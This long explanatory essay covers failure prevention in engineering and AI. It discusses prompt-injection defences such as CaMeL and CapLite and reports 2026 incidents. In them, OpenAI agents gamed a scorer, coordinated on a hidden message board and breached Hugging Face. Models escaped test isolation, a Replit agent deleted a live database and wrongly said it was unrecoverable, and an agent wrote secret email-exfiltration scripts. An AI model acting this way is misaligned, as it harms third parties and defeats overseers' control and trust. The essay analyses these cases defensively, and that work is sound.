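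After the first Tyler accident, AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Therac-25 and couldn't reproduce the error. After the second, the hospital's physicist worked with the operator to reproduce it and found that it depended on how fast she typed. Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal this. AECL claimed 2,700 hours of use during testing, and even if none of those hours produced an overdose, the 3/n rule would support only a claim of fewer than one overdose per 900 hours. The company's 1983 safety analysis, which left out programming errors, nevertheless put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion.

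The Therac-20 had the same fault, but it hurt nobody. Leveson and Turner describe how Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. It would then run normally for months. The students made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, which triggered the fault. The protective circuits kept the beam off each time, even though nobody yet knew the fault existed.

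The circuits could do this because every overdose has to come through the beam. However the software fails, a circuit at the beam only has to check the radiation and the position of the equipment. In January 1987 a different software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, which repairing the Tyler fault alone would not have prevented. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then insisted on an interlock for the turntable that positioned the equipment, and AECL added a circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, inspectors found no errors in the code for two other functions, but it was too complex for them to be confident in it, so AECL fitted interlocks there too. An FDA official quoted by Leveson and Turner was not certain that the agency had found every software problem, but was confident that the new features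 would prevent another catastrophe.

The Therac-20's interlock circuits turned a deadly failure into a nuisance. The treatment still failed, because a machine with a blown fuse can't treat anyone. To protect patients from software faults, the circuits had to be independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, a review of the lessons thirty years later, Leveson (2017) finds that software still often replaces hardware interlocks and often controls the ones that remain. When software controls an interlock, a software fault could both cause the danger and disable the protection.

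### Keeping data out of database commands

Programs use a language called SQL to give instructions to databases. A carelessly written program builds each instruction by pasting in whatever the user typed. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname and puts apostrophes around the name to mark where it begins and ends. A search for O'Brien will fail, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and "Brien" as part of the instruction. In SQL injection, an attacker exploits the same flaw to read or change the database.

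Programmers who try to filter out dangerous text have to foresee every form it might take. They can avoid this by using a parameterised query, which guards the point where the user's text enters the query. The program sends the database an instruction with a blank where the name should go. The database interprets the instruction before the program supplies the name, so it can't treat any part of the name as an instruction. It finds O'Brien's account as usual, and it treats an attacker's text as a surname that matches nobody.

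The remedy took a long time to spread. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010. By then many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare in websites. Defaults matter because a site with 500 safe queries and one built by pasting in user input is still open to attack.

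### Memory safety in Android

Programs written in C and C++ can easily misuse memory. If a program reserves space for ten numbers and then writes an eleventh, it may overwrite whatever comes next, and attackers can sometimes use such a mistake to take over the machine. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these mistakes. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects many kinds of unsafe code and adds checks that stop the program before it reads or writes outside the space it reserved. The compiler is a good place for these protections because all the code has to go through it.

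Google has been writing more and more of Android's new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. He estimates around 1,000 of these flaws per million lines in Google's C and C++ code and 0.2 per million in its Rust, based on one potential flaw found in about 5 million lines. One flaw is a tiny sample, but the 4.7/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.94 per million lines, which is still about a thousand times lower than the C and C++ figure. The comparison is somewhat unfair because people have had longer to find flaws in the older code, but this could hardly explain a thousandfold difference.

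That one flaw was in "unsafe" Rust, code in which programmers take responsibility for some of the compiler's checks themselves, for example to control hardware. Such code makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, and it is marked, so reviewers know where those checks are missing. Google caught the flaw before release, and a separate safeguard in the way Android allocates memory would have stopped attackers from exploiting it.

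This kind of safety can also save work. Vander Stoep found that changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than those in C++, and that Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. These savings apply to new code, and old code is harder to replace. Jacobs explains in *Google adds Rust to Pixel 10 modem to block attacks* that a phone's modem runs tens of megabytes of mostly secret C and C++, and that rewriting it all is unrealistic in the near term. Google instead put a small Rust component in front of the old code to read DNS messages, which phones use to look up internet addresses.

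Google has come close to removing memory-safety flaws from its new Rust code, but Android's old code still contains them. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the worst flaw in Android's November 2026 security update was an overflow in a C++ file with a copyright notice from 2017.

### Three conditions for removing a class

Engineers succeeded in these cases because they could describe the class exactly, every instance had to pass a point they could guard, and they could accept the drawbacks of guarding it.

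A description is exact enough if a simple check can apply it without knowing the cause of the failure. A check can apply "the radiation exceeds this level" but not "the treatment is bad for the patient." The description also has to cover the harmful cases. Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not from code that fails to meet them. For example, an interlock with its limit set too high would work as specified but still allow harmful doses of radiation.

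A guard removes a class of failure only if every route to the failure passes through it. Old C++ files and pasted queries bypass the guard, so the class remains even if it becomes much rarer. This matters most when an attacker is looking for a way around the guard.

A guard also prevents some useful things. An extreme example is not building the system at all, which Downer observes is the only certain protection against a normal accident. This removes every class of failure at once, but a society that wants electricity or air travel may not accept going without them.

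### Can prompt injection be removed?

In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material that a language model will read, such as a web page or a job applicant's CV, and the model acts on it. This looks like SQL injection, since text that should be data works as a command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests a similar cure exists. A database handles instructions and data differently, so a parameterised query can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text before it, and has no separate place for instructions.

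Developers can defend against prompt injection by marking untrusted text, training the model to give it less weight or filtering out suspicious phrases. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder, but he distrusts filters because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using its own permissions for their benefit. He advises assuming that the model can be fooled and using safeguards outside it to limit what it can do. For example, he recommends that when a model reads something from a person, its permissions should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could already do.

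This advice moves the safeguard to a better place, much as the FDA did when it stopped relying on software repairs. Nobody can reliably prevent a planted instruction from misleading a model. But the agent must use a tool to carry out an instruction to send a file or make a payment, and ordinary software can check every use of a tool.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL around this idea (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). It uses two language models (Tallam and Miller, *Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program: read the invoice, find the amount, pay the supplier. The other model reads the invoice and returns the amount, but can't use any tools. CaMeL labels each piece of data with its origin and checks the labels against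 a set of rules before every use of a tool. Text hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the invoice. The hidden text could still make the second model return a wrong amount, but the label shows that the amount came from the invoice, and a rule could require the user to approve it.

Such defences also cause some legitimate tasks to fail. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that face prompt injection. They blame many of the failures on a strict policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky. A revised version of the CaMeL paper gives a completion rate of 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark in which attacks adapt to the defence, found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall but reduced usefulness the most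 on four of the five models tested. Progent, which limits an agent's privileges, reduced usefulness by up to 7 percentage points. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL's loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at writing plans.

That expectation is plausible, because weak models do very badly at it. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 freely available models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's plans failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. Three other defences ask the agent's own model to write the security rules, and those rules let attacks through on 11 to 14 of the 15 models. Bad security rules are the more dangerous failure because they leave the agent exposed while appearing to protect it, whereas a plan that doesn't run does no harm, like a Therac-20 with a blown fuse.

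CapLite doesn't rely on the model to write any rules. It guarantees that planted text can't add a write, meaning an action that changes something, and that no write uses a recipient, amount, object or destination that the user didn't state. This guarantee defines the class of failure very exactly. Under attack, agents with CapLite completed 29.0% of their tasks, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, while processing less than a fifth as much text. With small models, the class can be removed, but doing so leaves completion rates far too low for most businesses.

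Even a perfect check on tools would not prevent all harm from prompt injection. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer to the user, so a planted sentence could end up in a summary and mislead the user. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, which might include text copied from somewhere else. Private information can also leak through indirect signs, such as how long a program takes to run. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, propose further safeguards for each of these problems. Some of these safeguards, such as scanning the agent's answers for suspicious wording, would again require recognising individual attacks.

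### Why language models make false statements

False statements are harder to remove, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explains why. A model first learns by imitating a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows recurring patterns, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. Asked for a birthday it has never seen, the model produces a plausible date, because dates follow such questions in the text. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The argument uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the share not yet seen.

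Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Developers who choose the model with the best score will tend to choose one that guesses.

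The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model with a 75% chance of being right would expect 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points from answering, the same as from abstaining. If its chance is lower, it should abstain.

OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It made about a third as many false statements, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. But more than half of the answers it did give (26 out of 48) were still wrong. This kind of abstention makes false statements rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because a model can only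 withhold the mistakes that it can tell apart from its correct answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements are avoidable, since a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli had concluded the opposite in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the 2024 paper counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, even an honest "I don't know".

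Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raises the more practical objection in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025). He argues that people would quickly abandon a chatbot that declined to answer 30% of their questions, and that measuring uncertainty properly takes extra computing. He thinks the extra computing is justified where mistakes have serious consequences, as in medicine. His prediction about users is a guess, and people might come to prefer a chatbot whose answers they could trust. But he is right that the database program, which would avoid false statements completely, would have few of the uses people want a language model for.

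False statements as a whole fail the first condition. Every statement passes through the model's reply, where a developer could easily place a guard, but the guard would have to distinguish true from false on every subject. Narrower classes are more promising. A program can search a library's catalogue for every book a model cites and delete any reference it can't find. This removes citations of books missing from the catalogue, including some real but obscure ones, but it doesn't catch citations of real books that don't support the claim. An airline could have its chatbot display the official fare rules word for word, which would stop it from inventing a refund policy, though it might still show a customer the wrong rule.

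### Taking away the permission to delete

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in one task out of 1,000, and a firm instruction never to delete anything makes this a hundred times rarer. A million tasks would still lead to ten wrongful deletions on average. The instruction is more text for the model to take into account, and the model may misread it or give more weight to something else. In 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing.

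If the company withholds the permission instead, the agent can still attempt a deletion, but the operating system or database blocks it. The same check applies whether the attempt comes from a misunderstanding, a planted instruction or a bug in the agent's software, just as the Therac-20's circuits applied to every fault in its software.

Withholding a permission is also easier to test than giving an instruction. To show with 95% confidence that an instruction keeps wrongful deletions below one in 100,000 tasks, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a wrongful deletion, and would have to repeat them after changing the model. A permission check follows a fixed rule that an engineer can read and test in an afternoon, and the rule stays the same when the model changes.

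But the description has to be broad enough. An agent that can't delete a file but can edit it may still erase its contents. An agent that can run any program, or that finds an administrator's password, may be able to bypass the check. A company that wants to protect its records therefore needs to give the agent read-only access or a copy to work on, and make sure it can't obtain wider permissions.

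The cost depends on how often the agent has a good reason to delete. If this happens in 2% of 10,000 tasks and each takes $3 of a person's working time, the company pays $600, which is cheap protection for a customer database. For an agent whose only job is to clear out old files, the cost would make the agent pointless, and the company would do better to make deletions reversible.

### Which AI failures meet the conditions now?

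| Failure class | Can simple software recognise it? | Point that every instance passes | Cost of the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent destroys records it only needs to read | Yes | The permission check | Small |
| A planted instruction adds an action the user didn't request | Yes, if the user's request fixes the allowed actions | The check before each use of a tool | Moderate with strong models, high with small ones |
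| A planted instruction makes a summary misleading | No | The reply | No adequate guard known |
| The model cites a book that isn't in a given catalogue | Yes | The list of references | Small, with some real books lost |
| The model states something false | No | The reply | Most of the model's usefulness |

Two classes of failure, destroying read-only records and citing uncatalogued books, meet all three conditions today. Unrequested actions triggered by planted text meet them where a company uses a strong model, writes its rules correctly and can tolerate some failed tasks. *AutoDojo* similarly describes CaMeL as immune to reworded attacks only if its policies are correct.

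Many costly failures fall outside the table because the agent needs the permission it misuses. An airline's agent must be able to issue refunds, and simple checks cannot reliably distinguish a wrong amount from a correct one. The airline can prevent refunds above $200 by having its payment system reject them. A customer owed $80 may still receive $180, and the payment system could prevent that only by working out the correct refund itself.

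## Were recent AI failures predicted, and could they have been avoided?

An airline that caps its AI agent's refunds at $200 has foreseen a type of failure and limited the damage before the first wrong payment. Four recent cases show how often developers do this in practice. OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. The security firm Irregular left AI models connected to the internet during tests that should have been isolated. A coding agent deleted a customer's database, and Waymo's driverless cars drove past stopped school buses. In each case, we should ask who had predicted what, in how much detail, and whether a measure available at the time would have stopped the failure.

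### Reward hacking and the Hugging Face breach

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is when a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. The paper predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as systems grew more complex, because a system with more strategies is more likely to have one that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

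This prediction described a class of failure and whether its rate would rise or fall. It gave no number, date or target, so nobody could have used it to protect a particular company ten years later.

The predictions had become much more specific by 26 June 2026, when METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR tries to estimate the length of task that a model can complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, reports that the agents that AI companies use internally plausibly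 had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

About two weeks after METR's evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded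 four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. | Agents continued to use a message board. |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the board and probing the network. | The staff on call advised that the test could continue. |
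| 5 July | After an internal server crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. |

On 8 July agents used a different method to set up a new message board, and the attack on Hugging Face began three days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

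OpenAI could have prevented the breach by keeping the tests suspended until the agents had no way out. This was feasible, because OpenAI did roughly that on 20 July, when it stopped ExploitGym from running and at first cut off all outside access from its test environments. To make the same decision two weeks earlier, the staff only needed to take seriously the kind of failure they had just seen. They didn't need to know that the agents would attack Hugging Face, or how. A longer suspension would have delayed tests that OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs.

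OpenAI could also have removed much of the agents' reason to cheat by leaving out unsolved tasks. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Leaving them out might have hidden a new ability, however, since a task that no model has solved may be the first to reveal one. OpenAI could instead have run those tasks separately and watched them more closely.

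OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, and OpenAI's staff already knew what they were looking for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and nobody acted on the alert of 27 June.

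One misleading forecast came from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, which reported that in tests GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. Four days later, agents had carried out such an attack on Hugging Face, some of them running that model. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. The card may still have been right about a single agent. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, so testing one agent was a poor way to predict what hundreds could do together.

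Even people who knew this kind of failure well were wrong about the details of the Hugging Face attack. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had misunderstood when she joined the investigation, after OpenAI's first announcement. For example, she had assumed that a few agents escaped separately and that they wanted to steal the answers. She also hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. If an expert couldn't guess these details after the breach, probably no one could have predicted them before it.

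### Irregular's open connection

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models got out of tests that Irregular oversaw, and in some cases attacked real websites. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a Bloomberg conference that the cause was human error under time pressure. His staff had not set up the tests' isolation as intended, so the models did not have to break through it.

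Hindustan Times describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. They happened during tests in which Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of the test's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed.

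This class of failure was foreseeable without a theory of AI. People who set up isolated computers sometimes leave a connection open by mistake, and a model instructed to attack a target may then attack a real system. A simple safeguard would have been an automatic check that tries to reach an outside address before each test and cancels the test if it succeeds. This check doesn't depend on which setting was wrong or why, though it can miss kinds of connection it doesn't try.

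Lahav called the repair "very straightforward" and said his company finished it the same day. This is good evidence that the failure was preventable, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone noticed the fault. He has also published few technical details. His account suits the AI companies, because a wrong setting is less alarming than a model that can defeat good security, but he is also admitting a fault at his own firm.

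Because several developers relied on the same contractor, this was a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason. A second team at each developer could have tested the isolation independently. But complete isolation may make some models' hacking abilities harder to measure. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute argue that controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet, may be the best way to measure them.

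### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described this class of failure nine years earlier. Its example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and knocks over a vase on the way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room may contain far too many other fragile things to list. That argument is sound for robots in unfamiliar rooms, but a company's live database is easy to list, and Lemkin had effectively listed it when he ordered the freeze.

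This was therefore the most avoidable of the four failures. Programmers had long kept test databases separate from live ones so that an experiment couldn't destroy real records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. Because the remedy was familiar, he could announce within days that Replit would separate test and live databases automatically. Replit sells to people with little programming experience. A single database was probably simpler for them, but they were also the least likely to set up separate ones themselves.

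Developers now measure related failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 includes a test of whether models can finish a task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below its predecessor at avoiding overwrites. Such a score helps a customer choose between models, but it can't replace keeping the agent away from the live database.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers throughout the United States must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing, with some exceptions for divided roads. Waymo's engineers had programmed its driverless cars to do so. The danger had also been publicized in February 2023, when the Dawn Project, a campaign group, aired a Super Bowl advertisement in which a Tesla using driver-assistance software drove past a stopped school bus.

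In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus as children got off. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation the next month. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. In December Waymo formally recalled about 3,000 cars, but the recall was a software update it had already installed. More passes followed, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. It found that in one January case the car had stopped and its software had prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on.

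By the first update, engineers knew the class of failure, the city and the time of day. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses picked up and dropped off children, and Waymo refused. Doing so would have prevented nearly all the later passes in Austin, whatever their cause. It would also have taken the cars off the road for several of the busiest hours of each school day to prevent a failure that had not injured anyone. A less disruptive option would have been to keep the cars off school bus routes when buses were due.

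Engineers can easily be too confident in a repair like this. Suppose a car wrongly passes one in every 200 stopped buses it meets. Even if a software update does nothing, the car has a 61% chance of handling the next 100 encounters correctly. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show that the rate had fallen below 1 in 1,000. They could stage these encounters faster on a closed track, but might leave out whatever confuses the software on real streets.

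Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, perhaps 40 million times a school year by one national estimate, so 19 passes in one city do not show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. But an Austin school police official said that 98% of drivers who get one ticket for it don't get a second. A ticket corrects only one driver's behaviour, while a faulty update leaves the same fault in every car.

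### How hindsight distorts the record

All four failures look obvious now, partly because we know they happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Telling people that a different outcome had occurred made that outcome seem more likely, even if it was false. In a follow-up, asking people to answer as though they didn't know the result made little difference.

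METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the same evidence can look different before and after a failure. In June METR described the detected cheating as reassuring, because a company that could catch such open misbehaviour would probably catch worse. By August the same cheating looked like a warning that OpenAI should have acted on. METR had also warned that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to avoid detection, so its reading was not careless.

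Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, argue that unfamiliar harms are hard to foresee even when they seem predictable afterwards. They examined the social impact statements in 35 AI research papers. Some researchers were confident that their work could do no harm, and others left responsibility for any harm to whoever used it. General checklists don't fully solve this problem, because they can narrow what people think to look for.

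A dated record is the best protection against hindsight bias. OpenAI's alert of 27 June predates the breach, so nobody has to rely on memory to know that it happened. But most alarms about rare failures are false, so judging the staff on call fairly would also require knowing how many similar alerts had led to nothing. Letting the test run was a more understandable mistake if they had investigated 500 harmless alerts that month than if they had investigated two.

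Publicity can also affect how many incidents are reported. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July fell within those 30 days. The increase is small, and people may have been more alert to such incidents or using more agents.

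### Failures that never happened

Accident reports also leave out the warnings that prevented accidents. If engineers receive 100 accurate warnings, act on 90 and ignore 10, the record will show ten failures, all of them predicted, and a reader could conclude that engineers never listen to warnings. This selection effect is the reverse of the one that makes surprising accidents so common in the record of a well-designed machine.

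The millennium bug, or Y2K, is the best-known case. Many programs stored years as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew what kind of failure to expect and exactly when many instances would occur. The research firm Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the danger had been imaginary.

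Some evidence supports their view. Countries such as Italy started late and spent much less, yet had few serious problems. But those countries also benefited from software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere. Some of the failures that still happened were serious. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The faults were therefore real, but nobody knows how many disasters the repairs prevented or how much of the money was wasted.

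Some warnings turn out to be wrong, and someone who studies only failures will miss them. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, partly because people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. When OpenAI released it that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have helped, but the large-scale misuse OpenAI feared didn't follow the release either. People did misuse later, more capable models in these ways, so the warning was right about the kind of misuse, though wrong about GPT-2.

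### Why predicted failures still happen

A specific warning can also fail to prevent an accident. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rockets' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had warned in a memo six months earlier that such a failure could cost lives. The evening before the launch, with a freezing night forecast, he and his colleagues argued that the cold would stiffen the rings. Thiokol at first advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, but its managers reversed the advice after NASA officials objected.

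Boisjoly had predicted which part would fail, why, under what conditions and with what consequence, but he could not prove that this launch would fail. Nobody could prove that it was safe, either. He later complained that the managers had put the burden of proof on the wrong side by asking the engineers to show that the launch was unsafe.

The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. The presidential commission on the accident found that the rings showed heat damage on all four earlier flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. The engineers' charts that evening left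 out most of the undamaged flights, so the managers couldn't see the pattern.

If monitoring raises a serious alarm during one of its own tests, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on call on 27 June would probably have stopped the test. The rule will also stop many harmless tests, and it will last only as long as managers accept the delays.

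Warnings also fail when they don't reach the people who make the decisions. One team at OpenAI had seen agents using the message board in May, but in early July the board and its importance were still not apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents. Kelley's memo, written before the Three Mile Island accident, similarly got lost between departments.

Even when the right people know about a failure, they may fix it without preventing others of the same kind. OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used, and Waymo changed its software, but both had similar failures afterwards. OpenAI's training was also making later agents more likely to break into parts of their environment, because it sometimes rewarded agents that got the right result that way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned that an agent that finds an easy way to earn a high reward won't be inclined to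 stop.

A measure against one failure can contribute to another. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection, but it isn't sure.

Boyarskaya and colleagues quote David Collingridge, who observed in 1982 that a technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee the need, and expensive to change once the need is clear. Replit could have separated its databases easily before it had many customers. Waymo had to correct thousands of cars already on the road.

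### When is a warning worth acting on?

Some predicted failures happen because preventing them would have cost too much. Suppose engineers know that a system has a fault with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million loss this year, which is an expected loss of $100,000. If they know where the fault is and can remove it completely for $50,000, the company should pay, because it saves $50,000 on average. If they don't know where it is, the only sure protection may be to shut the system down for the year. That isn't worth doing if it costs $1 million, ten times the expected loss.

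The $50,000 repair is worth making if the chance of the loss is above 0.5%, but the shutdown is worth it only above 10%. Knowing where the fault is therefore makes a much smaller risk worth acting on. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be in any of 20 components, and each costs $50,000 to repair. Repairing one at random removes only $5,000 of expected loss, and repairing them all costs as much as the shutdown. But a search certain to find the faulty component would be worth up to $50,000, since the company could then repair only that one.

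If the $50,000 repair has only a 40% chance of removing the fault, it saves $40,000 on average, which is less than it costs. Uncertainty about the risk can make a repair more worthwhile. A company that thinks the chance of a loss is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10% should use the average, 3.7%. That raises the expected loss to $370,000, which still isn't enough to justify the shutdown.

The check Irregular lacked would have been even more worthwhile than the $50,000 repair. If testing the isolation before each run cost $100 and always worked, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of a $10 million loss was above 1 in 100,000 per run. OpenAI's decision was harder to put a dollar figure on, but by 7 July its staff knew which test and server the trouble had come from, and pausing one kind of test costs much less than shutting down a company.

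The rule assumes that the company can afford to lose $10 million. A small firm that would go bankrupt should pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back. The rule also works only if the decision-maker counts everybody's losses. If nine-tenths of the $10 million would fall on other people, the company's own expected loss is only $10,000, and a manager who counted only that loss would refuse to pay for the $50,000 repair. Hugging Face, for example, had to respond to a breach that began in another company's test.

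A company that follows the rule and sensibly refuses the $1 million shutdown still has a 1% chance of losing $10 million. If that happens, investigators may find the warning in its files and treat the refusal as reckless. To judge the decision fairly, they would need to consider what the company knew at the time about the probability and size of the loss and the price of the alternatives.

### What the law counts as foreseeable

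Tort law, which covers harm that people wrongly cause one another, can make companies pay for losses they would otherwise leave to others. In a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test much like the cost rule. A person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Under this test, a company would be negligent for refusing the $50,000 repair but not for refusing the $1 million shutdown. Courts seldom do this arithmetic explicitly because they rarely have reliable numbers.

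Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) explains that people have a duty to take prudent precautions against foreseeable harm. In an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's land and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire, saying that he would chance it. The haystack caught fire and burned down the neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinarily careful person. Rane argues that erratic behaviour shouldn't excuse an AI model or the people responsible for it either.

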